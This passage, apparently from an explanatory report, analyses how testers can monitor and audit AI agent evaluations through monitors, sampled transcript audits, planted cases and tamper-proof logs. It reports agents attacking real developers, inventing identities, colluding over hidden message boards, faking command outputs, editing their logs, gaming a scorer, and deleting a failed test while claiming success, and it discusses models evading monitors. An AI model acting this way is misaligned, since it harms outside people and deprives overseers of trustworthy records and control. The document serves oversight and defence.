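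The estimate also leaves out false alarms. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and each took 300 actions, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would have produced 24,000 false alarms, or 2,000 hours of work at five minutes each. A correct alert mixed in with them might have waited a long time for an answer. To judge the monitor fairly, OpenAI would have to run the same version on every transcript from those weeks, including the harmless ones, and report how often it would have paged someone.

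A replay also cannot show what the staff would have done. On 27 June they let a run continue despite a correct alarm. A monitor's alert that quoted the agents' plans might have persuaded them more than one about network scanning. But they might also have seen the plans as more of the odd behaviour that people expect in a hacking test.

OpenAI tests its monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its current internal traffic and has people try to defeat the system. Audits of ordinary traffic can show how often the system raises false alarms, which a replay of one attack does not, and simulated attacks can test behaviour that has not yet happened.

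### Monitoring at AISI and agents that are harder to monitor

AISI's alarm in July came up to three days after the agents began contacting outsiders. A monitor that read their actions might have detected the invented identities on the first day. AISI made real-time monitoring a condition for resuming its highest-risk tests and had it in place by 1 October.

Monitoring suits AISI's kind of evaluation well because, judging by the calculation above, a small team could investigate every alert from 122 runs. It is less clear whether a monitor that works on today's agents will work on future ones.

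AISI's *Technical primer* (2 December 2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitorability depends on the agent as well as the monitor. AISI warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

In AISI's tests of models before release, several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than Taylor and colleagues had expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in AISI's tests, a monitor reading only actions missed more with recent models than with earlier ones.

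Monitors that read a model's reasoning face a related problem, since experiments at OpenAI suggest that written reasoning will become a less reliable guide as models improve. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that better base models and some design changes increased models' ability to solve problems without writing out the steps. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could also increase their ability to control what their written reasoning contains. Having these abilities doesn't prove that a model will hide anything, and OpenAI calls both imperfect measures.

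Testers therefore need to measure a monitor's error rates again whenever they test a stronger agent. This is difficult because an evaluation before release may be the first time anyone has run the new model on thousands of tasks. Testers can start with a small batch of runs in a sealed sandbox, have people read the records closely, and use what they learn to set the monitor's threshold before launching the rest. Limits on network access should stay in place whatever the monitor's results, since a missed alert does much less harm when the agent cannot reach the outside world.

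## Auditing a sample of runs afterwards

If a monitor misses a harmful action, testers may never learn of it unless someone reads the run. In a sampled audit, people read the transcripts of a fraction of the finished runs. This is too late to stop a harmful action, but testers can use the audit to estimate how common a problem is, learn what the monitor misses, and find faults in the set-up. They can also warn the people affected, as Anthropic did in July, months after some of the attacks.

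### What a random sample can find

If auditors choose runs at random, a short formula gives their chance of reading at least one bad run, meaning a run with a harmful action in it:

**chance of including a bad run ≈ 1 − (1 − share of runs read)^(number of bad runs)**

Ten of the 122 runs in AISI's July evaluation contained unsanctioned actions. If AISI had read 12 runs at random, the formula gives about a 64% chance that it would have read at least one of the ten. The exact figure is 66%, because auditors don't read the same run twice. AISI would probably have learned that something was wrong, but it would have had only a 10% chance of reading any particular run, so it would probably have missed the one in which the agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

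In the example evaluation, one reviewer seat is enough to audit 60 of the 3,000 runs in 60 hours, at an hour per run. Each run has 300 actions, so the auditor spends an average of 12 seconds on each, less than half the time assumed for approving one. Auditors can work faster than approvers because they can skim routine steps and return to an earlier one when something looks odd. If only one of the 3,000 runs is bad, there is a 2% chance that the sample includes it.

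Sixty clean transcripts prove less than they seem to. If 5% of all runs were bad, each run read would have a 95% chance of being clean, and the chance of 60 clean runs in a row would be about 5%. Testers can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 5%, which still allows for 150 bad runs in the evaluation. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three:

**highest plausible rate after a clean sample ≈ 3 ÷ number of runs read**

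The table shows what larger samples would achieve at an hour per run, assuming that auditors recognise every bad run they read.

| Runs read | Seats | Chance of including a single bad run | Chance of including at least one of 10 | Chance of including at least one of 30 | Highest plausible rate if all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 2% | 18% | 46% | 5% |
| 300 | 5 | 10% | 65% | 96% | 1% |
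| 1,000 | 17 | 33% | 98% | Nearly 100% | 0.3% |

All of these samples are too small to reliably catch incidents at the rate Irregular reported, which was fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. At that rate, a sample of 60 has at most a 0.6% chance of including an incident. To show that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, auditors would have to read 30,000 runs and find no incidents. The example evaluation contains only a tenth as many runs, and reading 30,000 would take four times as many hours as approving every action in it.

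Random samples measure common problems much better than rare ones. At AISI's July rate, a sample of 60 runs would include about five bad ones, and the chance of including none would be below 1%. If auditors found five, their best estimate of the rate would be 8%, with a plausible range of about 3% to 18%. Even with that much uncertainty, the result would justify stopping the evaluation.

A problem that affects one run in 50 is harder to measure. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in around 2% of them, and severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about as many. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then declared the set of tests converted. Someone who read 60 of these sessions at random would have about a 30% chance of seeing no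 severe case of monitor evasion.

### Choosing which runs to read

Auditors have a better chance of finding a problem if they read the runs most likely to contain one. Companies' internal auditors already work this way. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes risk-based auditing, which sets priorities by an organisation's risks instead of auditing each department in a fixed rotation.

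Choosing runs by the model under test can make an audit more likely to find bad ones. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 contained unsanctioned actions. If AISI had taken all 12 of its audited runs from those 43, the chance of reading at least one bad run would have risen from 66% to 96%. But the audit would have missed the bad run with GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI would also have needed some reason to suspect Mythos 5 beforehand, such as the results of a small first sample.

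Monitor scores, outbound traffic and run length can also help auditors choose which runs to read. Even if a monitor raises too many false alarms to investigate them all, auditors can rank the runs by score and start with the highest. The destination of traffic is more informative than the amount, because an agent that downloads a large tool may send more requests than one that writes to a stranger. Long runs deserve attention because many of the summer's attacks came late in them. Very short runs do too, because in the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR, agents recruited "sacrificial" colleagues to end their runs early so that the group could learn how the scorer worked.

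Auditors also have to decide which part of a run to read. Irregular's incidents usually began hundreds of steps in, so the last third of a run is a good place to start. At 12 seconds per action, reading the last 100 actions takes 20 minutes, so in 60 hours an auditor could cover 180 runs instead of 60 runs. If the harm always came in the last third, the chance of finding a single bad run would rise from 2% to 6%. If it were equally likely at any point, the chance would still be 2%, because the auditor would read the same number of actions. An auditor who starts late may also miss context. For example, a login to an email account looks ordinary unless the auditor knows that the agent invented the account's owner 200 actions earlier.

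A sample weighted towards suspicious runs gives too high an estimate of how common the problem is, unless auditors correct for the weighting. They can do so by treating each bad run as a representative of the others in its group:

**estimated bad runs in a group = bad runs found × runs in the group ÷ runs read in the group**

Suppose the monitor gives 200 of the 3,000 runs a high score. Auditors read 40 of these and find four bad ones, so they estimate that 20 of the 200 are bad. They also read 20 of the other 2,800 at random and find no bad ones. By the rule of three, up to about 15% of those 2,800 could be bad, or roughly 400 runs. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the runs that the monitor scored low.

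For this reason, auditors should always spend some of their hours on randomly chosen runs, even though most of those hours will turn up nothing. If they had found one bad run among the 20, it would have represented about 140, and testers would have had to consider that the monitor might be missing most of the harm. Testers can also combine random samples from similar evaluations. If they read 20 random runs in each of 15 evaluations and all are clean, the highest plausible rate of bad runs falls to 1%, provided that the models and the set-up haven't changed much in between.

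### Measuring the auditors

The calculations so far hold only if auditors recognise every bad run they read. If they recognise only 70% of bad runs, a 2% chance of finding a single bad run falls to 1.4%, and 60 reports of clean runs are weaker evidence than if the runs were known to be clean.

Testers can measure how often auditors catch bad runs by planting known cases among the transcripts, as airports do with images of weapons. Planting is more useful here than at an approval desk, because auditors read so few runs that they may never see a genuine bad one. Twenty planted transcripts would add 20 hours to the 60-hour audit. If the auditors caught 18, their true detection rate could plausibly be between 68% and 99%.

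The planted cases have to resemble what auditors are looking for. AISI says that showing invented attacks are representative of real ones is a difficult, unsolved problem in testing automated monitors, and the same doubt applies to transcripts invented to test human auditors. Testers can instead use records of real incidents, such as the PyPI run, whose whole transcript Anthropic has published. Auditors who follow the field might recognise that transcript, so testers would have to change the names and details.

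Auditors also need to be free to report bad news. Gomez and colleagues explain that internal auditors report directly to a company's board, which keeps them independent of the managers whose work they check. Likewise, the people who built an evaluation's sandbox should not be the only ones who decide whether a strange connection in a transcript matters.

### Finding faults in the set-up

A harmful action may occur in one run in thousands, but a faulty prompt or a broken tool usually affects many runs. If a mistake affects a tenth of the runs, a random sample of 20 transcripts has an 88% chance of including at least one affected run. A small audit is therefore a quick way to check the set-up, especially if auditors read the first finished runs while testers can still correct the rest.

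AISI's review in July found the misconfigured prompts as well as the attacks. An earlier AISI review of 6,390 transcripts, described in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, found refusals and faults in tool use, both of which can make an agent look less capable than it is. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* notes that testers mostly report average pass rates, which can hide important details. An agent that refuses to start a task gets the same score as one that tries everything and fails.

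Some faults don't show up in transcripts. In Irregular's environment, the machines were connected to the internet in all the runs concerned, but the agents stayed inside the simulation in almost every run. An auditor could have read dozens of those transcripts without seeing any sign of the connection, so an audit can't replace a test of the network before launch.

### How organisations reviewed whole evaluations

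After the July incidents, AISI reviewed all 122 runs rather than a sample. Over the following hours and days, it scanned the transcripts with software and had experts analyse them by hand. It then looked for similar behaviour in older evaluations, and by August it had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts containing close to four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. At an hour per transcript, one person working full time would need more than 20 years to read them.

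The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had a similar problem when it looked for agents that cheated on its tests. It had evaluated too many models on too many benchmarks for people to read every transcript, so it built a system on Inspect in which language models review the transcripts first.

Anthropic ran the largest search. It first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed the January attack, because that transcript was not among those it believed could have had internet access. Reviewing the transcripts more carefully or drawing a larger random sample from the same list would not have helped. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from evaluations unrelated to hacking and the logs of agents that had worked for other agents. It first looked for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and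 Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that had them, about 2% of the total.

The second search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. This is reassuring, because finding known incidents tests a search in much the same way as finding planted ones. But four incidents is a small sample, and a search that missed nearly half of all such incidents would still have about a 10% chance of finding all four.

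METR and Redwood Research had about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI. If each had contained only one million tokens, three people would have needed several years to read them all. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had AI models do much of the reading of the agents' message board.

They disclosed the limits of their work. Nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July, although agents had used hidden message boards since May and remained inside OpenAI's systems after the 13th. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI also supplied the transcripts, which focused on the attack. More than 7% of them contained faked command outputs, but the transcripts were not a random sample, so this percentage is not a reliable estimate for the tens of thousands of agents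 that OpenAI launched.

### Transect

AISI released a tool in October to help people understand very long runs. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) argue that reviewers' time cannot grow as fast as the volume of transcripts. They also warn that handing the work to language models can replace unread transcripts with claims nobody can verify.

Testers first describe the evaluation to Transect and define the kinds of activity they want to track, such as debugging or writing. Two kinds of scanner then go through the transcript. Structural scanners use no language model and extract recorded facts, such as when an agent launched another agent or received a message from a person. Judged scanners use a language model to label what the agent was doing. Transect puts the results of both on one timeline, and a reviewer can click any label to read the passage behind it.

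Pilditch and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a single run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a machine-learning paper. The run produced about 13 million tokens, and 89% of them came from the 79 subordinate agents that the main agent launched. The timeline showed that the run began with a long period of work on permissions and tools and ended mostly with writing and self-review. The judge labeled only two of the main agent's 580 outputs as forming hypotheses. Either the agent rarely formed hypotheses, or the judge missed some because it could give each output only one label. The tool can't determine which explanation is right, but a reviewer can open the passages to check.

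The judge labelled every output five times and gave about 82% of them the same label each time. This consistency doesn't show that the labels are right, since a model can repeat the same mistake. To check them, testers need labels from people who worked independently. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* includes a check of the automated scanner against a subset that people have labelled. Transect can also have a second model re-examine the judge's labels that have low confidence or low agreement, plus a few chosen at random. Auditors similarly read the suspicious runs plus a random share.

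One experimental scanner, relevant to concerns about agents secretly working together, matches each file that an agent reads with the agent that wrote it. In this run it found 922 such exchanges among 131 separate sessions, and the purpose of 558 of them remained unclear. The scanner left out some shell commands and direct messages, so it might well have missed OpenAI's agents, which at one point wrote to each other in directory names.

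If a report of this kind cut the time per run from an hour to 15 minutes, one seat could cover 240 runs of the example evaluation instead of 60. The chance that the sample includes any particular bad run would rise from 2% to 8%. Reviewers would depend on the labels to find the right passages, so the planted cases should go through the same software.

Any such analysis also involves many choices, including which runs testers select, which model judges them and how testers word the categories. Testers who try enough combinations can find one that makes the evaluation appear free of problems. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that coding agents that do the analysis for testers may misread data, make unjustified assumptions or pick convenient examples, and that the final output shows none of this. Pilditch and colleagues therefore advise testers to keep the original transcripts,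 the selection of runs, the settings and the judges' answers, so that someone else can repeat the work.

### Records that agents cannot alter

An audit depends on accurate records, and some of OpenAI's agents tried to rewrite theirs. METR found that they edited some accessible logs of their actions, but OpenAI produced the transcripts from other logs. The agents realised this and tried anyway. METR saw no case in which they changed the master record.

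Testers should store transcripts outside the sandbox, on a system that accepts new entries but prevents agents from changing or deleting old ones. They can also compute a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character, and store the code elsewhere.

Secure storage doesn't help if the entry was false when the software wrote it, as with the faked outputs METR found. To detect such entries, auditors need a second record from a source the agent doesn't control, such as the proxy's log of outside connections or a log kept by the computer that hosts the sandbox. If the transcript shows an agent waiting while the proxy's log shows 40 uploads, the auditors know to investigate those uploads.

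Evidence outside the testers' systems can disappear too. AISI's agent edited its public posts to look harmless after someone challenged them, so investigators should copy such pages as soon as they find them. Testers also need to keep records for a long time. Anthropic could identify the January attack in August only because it still had the transcript.

### From approval to sampling in stages

Testers might begin by approving every action and move to checking a sample once the results are good. Suppose, for comparison, that a health authority lets an AI system prescribe acne creams from a short list without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

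If 100 patients were treated without a serious error, the error rate would probably be below 3% by the rule of three, and with 500 patients it would probably be below 0.6%. That may be good enough for a short list of acne creams, and a patient who reacts badly can complain. But the strangers whom an agent attacks during an evaluation don't know they are part of a test. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusions.

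A similar schedule for the example evaluation might have people approve every action in the first 20 runs, read all of the next 280 afterwards, and then read 60 of the remaining 2,700. The three stages would take 50, 280 and 60 hours, or 390 in total, about a twentieth of the time needed to approve everything. With six reviewers on duty around the clock, the first two stages would last 55 hours, so the evaluation would take nearly twice as long as planned. If the first 300 runs were all clean, testers could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of runs were bad, but they would have learned almost nothing about incidents as rare as Irregular's.

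The schedule would also need a rule that one harmful action stops the evaluation or returns it to full approval. Testers should write that rule before the first run, when nobody is yet impatient for results. Before each relaxation of the approval requirement, reviewers should have to catch a set number of planted cases, because 300 approvals aren't evidence of safety if the reviewers weren't paying attention. Someone outside the evaluation team should decide whether to relax the requirement.

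The count should start again whenever the model, tools, prompts or network change. Gomez and colleagues rate assurance about a model's behaviour as the kind that goes out of date fastest. Testers often run an evaluation because a model is new, so many evaluations would never get past the early stages. An agent might also behave well while every action needs approval and differently once approval is no longer required. A first stage without problems is therefore weaker evidence about an agent than about a prescribing system that doesn't react to being checked.

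In the acne example, the system would still be limited to the short list of creams after the 500th patient. Testers should likewise keep the network closed and hold or refuse irreversible actions at every stage, however many clean runs they have read.
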